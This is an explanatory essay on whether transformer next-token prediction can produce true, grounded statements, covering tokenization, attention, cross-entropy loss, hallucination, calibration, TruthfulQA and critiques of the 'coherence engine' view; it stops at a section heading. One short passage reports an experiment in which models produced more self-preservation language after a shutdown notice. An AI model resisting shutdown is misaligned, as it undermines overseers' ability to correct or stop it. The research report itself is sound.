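# Whether next-token prediction can yield grounded truth

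## How a transformer continues text, and what is being asked

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Almost all the familiar ones, including GPT and Claude, use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Developers train the network by having it repeatedly predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting programs can answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. They can also produce falsehoods in the same confident prose as everything else, and people disagree about whether better training will fix this or whether it is inherent in learning by prediction.

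Some researchers hold the second view, which we will call the continuation view. They describe a transformer as a "coherence engine" that makes the parts of a text fit together but has no means of tracking what is true. Judging this view requires knowing roughly how a transformer gets from a prompt to its continuation. We will use the prompt "The capital of France is" as an example.

### From the prompt to the next word

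Before text reaches a transformer, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens (common words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. The transformer receives only these numbers. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "I like cats.", which becomes five tokens, with "cat" and "s" as separate tokens. The model documented in OpenAI's *gpt oss* uses a list of 201,088 entries. The prompt about France becomes five tokens, one per word.

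Each token number then selects a list of numbers, called the token's input embedding. These lists are learned in training, and the distances and directions between them come to reflect relations between words. In an example from the lecture notes, adding the embedding of "Germany" to that of "Sushi" and subtracting that of "Japan" gives a result close to the embedding of "Bratwurst". An input embedding doesn't depend on context, so "capital" starts out with the same numbers here as it does in "venture capital".

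The layers of the transformer supply the context. Each layer revises the list of numbers at every position, and the revised list is the token's hidden state at that layer. The revision is a plain sum, as the formula in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes clear:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention moves information between positions. For the last token, "is", the model multiplies the token's hidden state by a learned matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the hidden state of every token so far by two other learned matrices to get a "key" and a "value" for each. It scores the query against each key, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. If "France" had a weight of 0.6 and "capital" 0.3 (invented figures), most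 of the information reaching "is" would come from those two words. Real models run many of these operations in parallel, with 64 in each layer of gpt oss. No token draws on the tokens after it. The feed-forward part is a small network that transforms the hidden state at each position separately.

By the last layer, the hidden state at "is" has to carry whatever the model will use to predict the next word, because the final step uses nothing else. That step multiplies this one list by a last matrix, which yields a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

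P(token a) = exp(z_a) / (sum of exp(z_b) over all tokens b)

For the related prompt "The capital of Germany is", the lecture notes describe a good result as one that gives "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one, and "Paris" a lower one still.

The probability a model gives "Paris" after "The capital of France is" measures how likely that word is to come next, not the model's confidence that Paris is the capital. Some of the probability goes to "a" and "known" because the sentence could also continue "a city of two million people" or "known for its museums", and neither continuation casts doubt on Paris being the capital. The formula also cannot return an empty answer, since the probabilities sum to one for every prompt, including "The capital of Atlantis is". A model can decline to answer only by giving a high probability to words that decline, such as "I don't know".

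The distribution also depends on everything earlier in the text. One test prompt in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) opens with a paragraph that describes Beijing as the capital and cultural heart of France, then asks for France's capital. The researchers expected a well-trained model to score near zero on prompts like this and to do well on the question alone. Whether "Beijing" is a mistake depends on whether the model is meant to name the real capital or continue the text.

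The network outputs only the distribution. A separate procedure picks the token, either by taking the most probable one or, more commonly, by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution, and other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, asked a small Llama 3 model which river flows through Braunschweig (it is the Oker) and varied the minimum probability a token needed to stay in the draw. With no minimum, the model answered "Ocker", a misspelling. With a minimum of 6 percent, it answered the Oste, another river in the region. At 15 percent, it answered the Oder and added in the same sentence that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. They conclude that a shorter list of candidates favours truthfulness, but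 one reported answer per setting is thin evidence, and the misspelled answer, given with no minimum, was arguably the closest to correct.

The self-contradiction does show how autoregressive generation works. The procedure picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the longer text. This loop repeats until the procedure picks a token that marks the end. The words "Oder River" were already part of the input when the model computed what should follow them, and the loop has no step for removing them.

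*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives almost no weight to this word-by-word manner of production, which critics often emphasize. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, and conversely, any distribution over whole texts can be broken down into next-word probabilities. Human speakers also produce one word at a time. The argument is purely statistical and expressly ignores computation, which matters because a transformer applies a fixed number of layers to each token. Still, the argument rightly directs the search for any limits of next-token prediction to what the model learns and what it can compute, since the output format by itself settles little.

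### Loss and perplexity

Before training, the matrices hold random numbers and the predictions are useless. Training adjusts the matrices to improve the predictions, scoring each one against the token that came next. The score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token.

Suppose the training text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8. The loss on that token is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At a probability of 0.01, the loss would be about 4.61, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. The training procedure works out how each number in the network affected the loss, shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to more text. The loss compares the prediction only with the text, and *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that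 the sentences aren't labeled true or false.

The average loss over many tokens is also called log-perplexity, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity. Perplexity can be read as a number of equally likely options. An average loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as though the model faced a fair coin toss at every token.

These quantities have recently become public measures of progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's figures for 13 models, tested on a sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to these figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and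 by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the probability that a typical model gives to the correct next token used to grow by about 2 percent a year and now grows by about 17 percent. Prediction is improving fast, but it is less clear how far this carries over to anything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity depends on the tokenizer and the data and leaves out all later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is struck by how well it tracks real-world performance, but notes that it does not measure success at tasks.

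### Base models, assistants and systems with tools

This training is called pretraining, and a network that has had no other training is a base model. A base model learns a good deal from pretraining. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists sentences whose last word a model could predict only by learning something else: that peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. A base model will also answer questions if they are framed the right way. After "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:" the likely next token is "Charles", and after that "Darwin". Without that framing, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because quizzes list one question after another.

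Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then often with rewards, for instance for solutions that a program can check. They also put text before the user's words. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the model receives an instruction to be helpful and to answer "concisely and correctly", then a marker, then the question about France. An assistant still emits one token at a time, but its probabilities now depend on which answers developers rewarded as well as on the text it was trained to match.

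Many products also include software that lets the assistant run a web search, query a database or execute code. The software adds the tool's output to the model's input, and the same layers process it along with the rest of the text. In Raschka's rough account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software (the "harness") lets the model apply it.

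People constantly confuse the three, and the answer to the title question may differ for each. Take a birthday that appears nowhere in the training data. A base model can get it right only by luck. An assistant might learn to reply "I don't know." A system with search could find the date if someone has published it, but some birthdays are unlisted and no search will find them, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Much of the theory concerns base models, whereas most users use only assistants, increasingly ones with search. A theorem about base models does not automatically apply to assistants, and an assistant's good record does not prove that prediction alone produced it.

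### Hallucination, calibration and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. For their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call this kind of hallucination extrinsic because it conflicts with the training data or the outside world. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

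Some authors instead define hallucination as any output without support in the training data or the prompt. The two definitions differ on lucky guesses. If a model invents a date that happens to be correct, it has hallucinated under the second definition but not under the first, which this report uses from here on.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the common example of a weather forecast: if the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. A language model may state a probability in words or imply one through its token probabilities, and the two may differ. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the 365 possible birthdays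 of a stranger is perfectly calibrated. But if it draws one date from that distribution and prints it in a fluent sentence, the sentence will be false 364 times out of 365, and the reader won't see the distribution.

Abstention, or declining to answer, makes a large difference to how a model is scored, because each factual question then has three possible outcomes. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model abstained on 1 percent of them, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. Over all the questions, o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. But someone deciding whether to believe an answer will care how often a model is right when it does answer, and that was about a quarter of the time for o4-mini and nearly half the time for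 gpt-5-thinking-mini.

### Two questions in one

The question "Can next-token prediction yield grounded truth?" is about both outputs and representations. For outputs, the question is whether a model's statements can be reliably true. We can settle that by checking statements, but the result depends heavily on which ones we check, so calling a model reliable means little without specifying a class of questions. Kalai and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that models rarely hallucinate the capitals of countries, which recur throughout the training data, while pretrained models have a great deal of trouble with one-off details.

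The question about representations is whether the hidden states that lead to the word "Paris" are connected to the city, or only to the word and the words that appear around it. Philosophers and computer scientists call a connection to the world grounding. Jurafsky and Martin treat grounding as a practical aid. In their view, contact with the world beyond text can help make stronger models, but models can already learn a remarkable amount from text alone. According to the continuation view, grounding is necessary for truth.

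Checking a model's answers will not by itself settle whether its representations are grounded, because accuracy and grounding can occur separately. A printed almanac lists every capital correctly, but any connection its sentences have to the world comes from the people who wrote them. A traveller who thinks Lyon is the capital of France is mistaken, but the belief is still about France. Similarly, attaching a search engine to a model may improve its answers without changing the nature of its hidden states, and finding a map of France in those states would not stop the model from making up a birthday. Anyone who argues from ungrounded representations to unreliable answers therefore needs a further premise that explains why a lack of grounding would make the answers unreliable.

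## The argument that transformers produce coherence and not truth

Two papers from 2025 try to supply such a premise. In September, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argued that hallucination follows from the design of the transformer itself. Ackermann and Emanuilov's *Incentives or Ontology* (2025), from December, is a rebuttal to OpenAI, whose researchers put much of the blame on tests that reward guessing. Taken together, the two papers make the following argument:

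1. Training rewards a model for coherent text and takes no account of truth.
2. The model's embedding space records which words occur together. It does not represent the world.
3. A transformer must always continue the text. It has no means of withholding an answer.
4. A transformer cannot tell a subject on which its training data are sparse from a fact that is missing altogether. Both give it only a weak signal for what comes next.
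5. Therefore, no amount of data and no change in rewards can make a transformer track truth. Only an outside system that checks its claims can prevent hallucination.

If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right about training and embeddings, a transformer has nothing to check a sentence against. The points about continuing and sparse data then explain why it invents an answer instead of stopping.

Ackermann and Emanuilov take much of their vocabulary from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people first encounter things as parts of a web of uses and purposes. For example, people encounter a hammer as something to build with before they see it as a handle with a head. People also live in time, have moods and care how things turn out, and all of this limits what makes sense to them. Attention gives a transformer a web of relations too, but Ackermann and Emanuilov call its semantic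 space "flat" because tokens relate only to other tokens. A flat space allows an impossible sequence of events as long as the words go together, whereas a "curved" space would exclude it in advance through the order of time or of cause and effect. Both terms are metaphors and don't refer to a curvature that could be calculated from the embeddings.

An ontology is an account of what exists and how it is related. Ackermann and Emanuilov use "pseudo-ontology" to mean the imitation of an ontology that a model builds from word statistics. The model places "Socrates", "Plato", "Athens" and "philosopher" close together because they often appear in the same texts, but Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that it understands nothing about how the men and the city were connected.

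An "ontological boundary condition" is a point where the imitation fails because the training text is too sparse or vague to supply the detail a prompt requires. This can happen when a prompt asks for the biography of a scholar who is obscure or never existed. The model then fills in plausible details, such as a birthplace or a list of publications, without detecting that anything was missing.

### Aristotle and Galileo

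The September paper's main example is a prompt that states that Aristotle learned important lessons about celestial motion from Galileo and asks how those lessons influenced his philosophy. Aristotle died in 322 BC and Galileo was born in 1564. Ackermann and Emanuilov expect that a model may reply with a fluent account of how Galileo's telescope reshaped Aristotle's cosmology. The names and the subject matter are related, and in a flat space the dates do not prevent such an answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov offer the prompt as an illustration and do not report any model's answer to it.

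They also concede that current leading models are less likely to make this mistake, which they attribute to reinforcement learning and retrieval acting as filters over an unchanged space. And they acknowledge that the same model often gives the correct dates when someone asks directly when each man lived. They say the direct question steers attention into a "factual subspace" where chronology matters, whereas a question about ideas does not.

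The concession about dates weakens the argument, because a model that can supply both dates has the information that rules out the meeting but fails to use it. That is a real defect, but it differs from having no representation of chronology, and more training might plausibly fix it. The prompt also presents the falsehood as fact, so a base model that builds on it is continuing the text it received, much like a model that names Beijing after reading a paragraph about Beijing as the capital of France.

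The example also fits poorly with the idea of a boundary where data run out. People have written a great deal about Aristotle and Galileo, and Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves place the prompt in a region where the words "cluster densely". Their December list of boundary conditions does include prompts that require finer distinctions than a model's associations allow, which could cover this case. But unless someone can measure that fineness beforehand, no one can identify the boundary until the model has made a mistake.

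A fairer test would use many pairs of thinkers whom nobody has written about together, some contemporaries and others centuries apart. Each prompt would state that one taught the other. If the space is flat, a base model should accept this about as readily for thinkers centuries apart as for contemporaries.

The September paper reports seven other prompts, with one GPT-4 output for each. The prompt about Marie Curie's most important discovery produced the answer that she discovered nuclear fission in 1950, sixteen years after her death. This is a factual error about a well-documented person. Several of the other outputs are failures of coherence, because they clash with the text before them or with ordinary sense. In one, the prompt places a flashlight in the drawer and batteries on the shelf, but the output places the flashlight on the shelf. In another, a man finishes his coffee, puts on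 his coat, picks up the vacuum cleaner and goes to the opera. These failures conflict with the theory, which holds that coherence is the one thing a transformer reliably produces.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also ran an experiment on twelve models, with ten trials per condition. In ten of the models, placing a fictional history of reasoning before a shutdown notice increased self-preservation language. The experiment shows that context influences what a model writes, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't test factual accuracy.

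### Parrots, sequence prediction and bullshit

The best-known forerunner is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mostly about the social risks of ever larger models, such as bias and undocumented training data. It also argues briefly that because a language pairs forms with meanings and the training data contain only forms, the models have no access to meaning. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, explained the parrot metaphor to Tech Brew (2021) by saying that the model is "haphazardly fitting together" what it has seen in training.

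Ackermann and Emanuilov hold that the architecture itself produces coherence. Bender and colleagues, however, argue that readers create it, because people cannot help imagining a speaker with beliefs and intentions behind the words. They reprint a passage in which GPT-3 answers questions about a Russian mercenary group and describes its leader's career in detail, and they call the passage only "seemingly" coherent.

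Bender later put the point more strongly. In a lecture covered by The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she compared a language model to a Magic 8 ball and said that its output is correct "just by chance" when it is correct at all. Taken literally, this is wrong, because language models are much more accurate about national capitals than about strangers' birthdays, and chance would not produce that difference. She may have meant that nothing in the process is directed at truth. That claim is more defensible, but it doesn't settle how often the output is true.

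Murray Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that predicting the word "Burundi" at the end of a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour is different from knowing which country lies there. A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned to with "the Shire". The first answer concerns a real event, the second a line of verse and the third a work of fiction, but the model produces all three by finding words likely to come next.

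In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he was concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate, and rejects many readers' impression that he meant language models are nothing more than next-token predictors. The word originally belongs to situations where someone is asked, for example, whether a pot is full of water, goes to look, and reports back. A bare model cannot do this, but the word becomes more fitting as developers add images, web access or a robot body. On this view, the difference between having beliefs and lacking them is a matter of degree, and it depends on the whole system rather than the transformer inside it.

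The third forerunner borrows the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter, in the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, misrepresents what he is up to, and what he says may well be true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply this to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They consider "bullshit" a more accurate word than "hallucination" because chatbots cannot care about truth and their designers built them to produce text that looks as though it states facts. As Humphries explains in a University of Arkansas recording, *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, they distinguish soft bullshit, which is anything produced without regard for truth, from hard bullshit, which requires an attempt to deceive the audience about the nature of the enterprise.

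*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit*, a reply on Springer Nature Communities, objects that Frankfurt's concept applies to agents and that a language model is not one. The objection is stronger against the charge of hard bullshit, which requires an intention, than against soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. Frankfurt's own remark that bullshit can be true matters more here, because we can't infer how often statements are false only from the fact that they were produced with indifference to truth.

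### Testing the premises

The claim that training rewards coherence and not truth is partly correct by construction, because the loss formula has no term for truth. But it has no term for coherence either. It rewards predicting the word the writer used. "The capital of France is Lyon" is as coherent as the same sentence about Paris, yet a model that gives Lyon a higher probability than Paris will incur a high loss, because people seldom write that sentence. How far this pushes a model toward truth depends on what people write, which is an empirical question. Ackermann and Emanuilov also claim that nothing in the objective "even permits" a transformer to track truth, which is a much stronger claim than the formula supports. A base model that favours true completions over equally fluent false ones, even for claims that appear nowhere in its training data, would be evidence against it.

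The claim also leaves out post-training, whose effect philosophers dispute. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares language models to Play-Doh, which its manufacturer first sold as wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children began playing with it and the company added colours and moulds. The paper argues that WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because there is little sign that the company ever reworked the formula for that purpose. Developers do rework language models to answer questions, so answering questions has become part of their function. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a model trained on human ratings still predicts likely words, but now the likely words that raters would approve of. This is fair where the reward is approval, since people can approve of falsehoods, but less apt where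 a program checks whether the answer is right.

Like Ackermann and Emanuilov, Marín (2026) argues in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* that embeddings record how words occur together and not whether statements are true, so "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" lie close together. Marín tested this on 800 questions about common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer, by measuring the angle between question and answer in embedding space. The angle separated true answers from false ones with a score of 0.478, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

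This is weaker support than it looks. A second measure in the same paper, which learns a typical direction from question to correct answer, scored 0.76 on that benchmark, but about 0.5 when it had learned the direction from other benchmarks. Marín also used whole-sentence embeddings from separate programs, not the hidden states of a model as it answers. Marín says that detectors that read hidden states work because they access information "the model has but doesn't surface".

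The Socrates example shows how word statistics could shape input embeddings, but the prediction depends on hidden states.

The contrast between co-occurrence and the world also has a logical problem. Someone with only a table of driving times between French cities could draw a reasonably good map of France, even though no entry in the table gives a location. Learning from one kind of data does not prevent a system from recovering the structure that produced the data. Ackermann and Emanuilov come close to granting this when they attribute correct answers to the traces of time and causation in language. Whether transformers recover such structure is an empirical question. The premise would be hard to defend if researchers could use a probe to read the truth of a statement from a model's hidden states, on subjects the probe was not trained on, and could change the model's answers by altering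 what the probe had found.

"Grounding" can also be defined so that no such result could refute the premise. If a representation is about the world only when its owner has lived in that world, then transformers lack grounding by definition, whatever their hidden states contain. This definition is legitimate, but it implies nothing about error rates.

The premise that a transformer must always continue is true only in a narrow sense, because the continuation can be a sentence such as "I don't know". For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce such sentences, but they regard this as one more pattern, which appears when the context resembles those in which the model learned to decline. The important question is then whether a model declines when it should, and the premise that it must continue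 doesn't help answer that.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a transformer cannot distinguish sparse data from a missing fact. Ackermann and Emanuilov assert this empirical claim without measuring the signals they describe as alike. They also treat several kinds of absence as one. A minor poet's birthday may be on record but missing from the training data, or may have appeared there once without the model retaining it, while an invented poet has no birthday to record. If a simple classifier could separate real but obscure people from invented ones using only a model's hidden states, the claim would be false as stated.

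But a model may not need to make this distinction to avoid hallucinating, because it can decline to answer in both cases. If the signal is weak whenever the model lacks a fact and strong whenever it has one, a model could learn to respond to a weak signal with "I don't know", without any concept of ignorance. Ackermann and Emanuilov's description of the boundary thus suggests a way to handle it. Cases where the signal is strong but the answer is wrong would support their argument better. Popular misconceptions are one example, since many people write that the seasons come from the Earth's changing distance from the Sun.

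The conclusion that no change in rewards can help depends on a further claim, that incentives cannot "alter the geometry of the embedding space". This is incorrect for post-training. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that developers' later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a detachable filter on top. Changing those weights changes the hidden states. Perhaps no reward produces the right changes, but showing this would require experiments with rewards. In the September paper, which is more hopeful than the December one, Ackermann and Emanuilov blame fine-tuning for penalizing refusals and recommend research on training objectives that reward a model for withholding an answer.

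Lin's broader reply is that the training objective does not settle what a finished system can do. One example is a genomics system with database access that scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Ackermann and Emanuilov could accept that result, since they also propose outside help for the transformer, in the form of an external checker that blocks unverified claims. They and Lin disagree about what the transformer can learn without outside help.

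The argument moves from "not trained for truth" to "cannot represent truth", but neither paper justifies that step. Training on an objective can produce abilities that the objective does not specify, if those abilities help the model meet it. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine two models, one good at answering questions about baseball and the other at giving baking advice. Both learned by predicting tokens, so that cannot explain why the first gives poor advice on whisking eggs. To explain the difference, we would have to examine what each model learned. We would have to do the same to find out whether a model has learned anything about truth.

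In 2022, Shanahan considered whether a model trained to predict text might develop internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge. He answered that such mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth, because the model has no external reality to compare its words with. This is a good reason to deny that a bare model can check its statements, but it does little to show that they are unreliable. A person in a windowless room cannot check whether it is raining, but may still know the capitals of Europe and know which ones they have forgotten.

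"Tracking truth" can mean checking claims against the world, which a transformer without tools cannot do, and it takes little evidence to establish that. It can also mean giving true answers and declining when the answer would otherwise be wrong, in which case the conclusion is a prediction about behaviour. A transformer that learned from rewards when to decline, and did so correctly on subjects and phrasings absent from that training, would be strong evidence against that prediction. Occasional errors would not rescue it, because even without a theory of flat space we would expect some prompt to fool any model. Ackermann and Emanuilov could still call the refusals a learned pattern. They could also define hallucination as fluent text without grounding, as they do in September, but that definition makes a model's correct answers hallucinations too.

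## Coherence: what training on the next token rewards

Ackermann and Emanuilov's first premise is that training rewards coherence regardless of truth. The loss formula is simple enough that we can work out exactly what it rewards.

### The model with the lowest loss

Take a point where many training texts share the same beginning and then diverge. Let p(a) be the share of those texts that continue with token a, and q(a) the probability the model gives to a. The loss on each text is −ln q(a) for the token its writer used, so the average is:

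average loss = −(sum of p(a) ln q(a) over all tokens a)

Subtracting and adding the sum of p(a) ln p(a) splits this into two parts:

average loss = −(sum of p(a) ln p(a)) + (sum of p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)])

The part without q is the entropy of the data, which measures how much the texts vary and does not depend on the model. The part with q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data. Since ln x is never more than x − 1, the negative of the divergence is at most the sum of q(a) − p(a), which cannot exceed zero because p and q each sum to one. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mix of continuations in the data.

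Suppose that 70 percent of the texts that discuss cracking your knuckles call it harmless, and 30 percent repeat the myth that it causes arthritis. (The shares are invented, and we will treat each answer as one token.) The entropy is about 0.61 nats, a nat being the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Four possible models then compare as follows:

| Probability the model gives the truth | Average loss (nats) | Divergence from the data |
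|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.78 |

The model that puts nearly all its probability on the truth has more than twice the loss of the 70/30 model, because it incurs a large loss whenever a writer repeats the myth. Its loss is even higher than that of a model that gives the truth and the myth equal probability. Training would push it away from the truth and toward the 70/30 split.

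The 70/30 model repeats the myth in three answers out of ten if software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and gives the truth every time if software always takes the most probable token. But if 70 percent of writers believed the myth, always taking the most probable token would produce the myth every time.

Ding, Hu and Fan (2026) write in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* that training favours continuations that are likely under the data distribution, "not necessarily statements that are verifiable". That is about as strong a claim as the result above supports. When nearly all writers get something right, the likely statement is also true.

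The model also sees context, which the example so far leaves out. Suppose half of the texts are medical reference works, 95 percent of which give the truth, and half are forum posts, 45 percent of which do. The overall share of texts that give the truth is still 70 percent. A model that ignores the source cannot get its loss below 0.61 nats. A model that recognizes the source from the wording can reach 0.20 on the reference works and 0.69 on the forum posts, for an average of 0.44. The loss therefore rewards a model for working out what kind of writer produced the text and what such a writer would say. In a novel where a grandmother scolds a child for cracking his knuckles, the best prediction is that she repeats the myth, even though it is false.

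Coherence is a more demanding target than it sounds. A model with the lowest loss would give the true answer in some contexts and the myth in others, so it would need some way to tell them apart. But a plain question often doesn't indicate which kind of text it belongs to.

### Popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tested how truthfully language models answer questions, distinguished two reasons for a false answer. One is that the model has not learned its training data well enough. For example, GPT-3 answered "What is 1241 × 123?" with 14812, which hardly anyone writes (the product is 152,643). Better training should reduce such errors. The other is that the false answer is likely in the training data, so better training should make these "imitative falsehoods" more common.

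"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested language models on 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so "No comment" passed. The largest GPT-3 model did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person who had web access. Only 21 percent of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 percent of the person's. The model always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the false answers.

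Larger models were generally less truthful. When Lin and colleagues asked four sizes of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In another family, GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on questions that had the same wording patterns but didn't involve a misconception, which suggests that they had learned more, including more of what people wrongly believe.

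The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions exaggerates the problem. They arrived at 437 of the 817 by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 model and dropping those it consistently answered correctly. The 58 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-3 was wrong in general, and the selection also biases the comparison between large and small versions of GPT-3. The decline in GPT-Neo/J is better evidence because they didn't use those models to select questions.

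The prompts also test the claim about context. If a base model has learned both the truth and the myth, a prompt that suggests a careful writer should bring out the truth. Changing GPT-3's prompt changed how often its answers were true, but not how often they were both true and informative. The prompts evidently affected how often the model gave noncommittal answers, rather than how often it supplied correct information.

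These scores are for base models from 2021, so they don't measure current assistants. Lin and colleagues added results for a few newer systems, including InstructGPT, an early assistant, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These systems scored higher, but still well below the human. Ding and colleagues describe TruthfulQA as a task-specific benchmark and list later benchmarks alongside it, such as HaluEval, a large collection of hallucinated passages labelled by people, and FActScore, which splits a long answer into single claims and scores each against evidence. TruthfulQA has been public for five years, so a newer model may do well on it partly because its training data included the answers.

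Lin and colleagues' lasting contribution is the distinction between imitative falsehoods and errors that arise from sparse data. Imitative falsehoods are the clearest case in which the training objective itself favours a false statement. They concluded that further training on goals other than imitating web text was a more promising remedy than larger models. Ackermann and Emanuilov rule out that remedy in their December paper.

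### Predicting text by modelling its source

The opposing argument is that a system cannot predict text very well without modelling whatever produced it. People associate this argument most with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. The usual illustration is a detective novel that ends with the words "The murderer is". A model can use patterns in which words go together to predict that a name comes next, but it has to have kept track of the clues to give the right name a high probability.

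A more technical version starts from compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a model that gives a token the probability q can be used to store that token in −log2 q bits, and anyone with the same model can recover the original exactly. The average loss, in bits, is therefore the average compressed length per token. In the knuckle example, the 70/30 model needs about 0.88 bits per answer, and the model that is 99 percent sure of the truth needs about 2. A model can compress text further by finding rules. A procedure for multiplying takes up far less space than a million lines of multiplication, and a model that has learned the procedure can also predict lines it has never seen. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4 5* summarizes the GPT-4.5 training team's view that a model that predicts unseen data well has "discovered structure".

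A system trained only to continue text may still learn to represent truth, because facts are among the causes of many texts. A reference work gives Paris as the capital of France because Paris is the capital, and a corrected arithmetic textbook gives 152,643 as the answer to a multiplication problem because that is the product. Where writers check what they write, a model that represents the facts will predict their text better than one that doesn't, so training can favour representing the facts even though truth is not part of the objective.

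But facts are only some of the causes of text, along with superstition, advertising and the conventions of vampire fiction. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what to do about a suspected vampire in real life, it recommended inviting the suspect in and driving in a stake. A perfect model of the people who write about vampires would encode both the fact that vampires don't exist and the methods of killing them in fiction. Sutskever's argument gives a reason to expect that a very good predictor has access to the truth, but not that it will state the truth when the preceding text makes something else more likely.

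The argument that low loss implies understanding is strongest for a model close to the optimum. Real models fall short of it by an unknown amount, because nobody knows the entropy of human text. A loss of 0.76 could be nearly all entropy or could include a good deal of divergence. The average also gives little weight to rare facts. Suppose one token in a thousand states an obscure fact, and a model improves from a probability of 1 percent to 90 percent on all of those tokens. The model has gone from near-total ignorance of these facts to knowing them, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0045 nats. Slightly better guesses about common words and punctuation could lower it by as much. A falling average could therefore easily hide the particular trouble that base models have with facts that appear only once, which a later section explains.

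### Loss as a measure of ability

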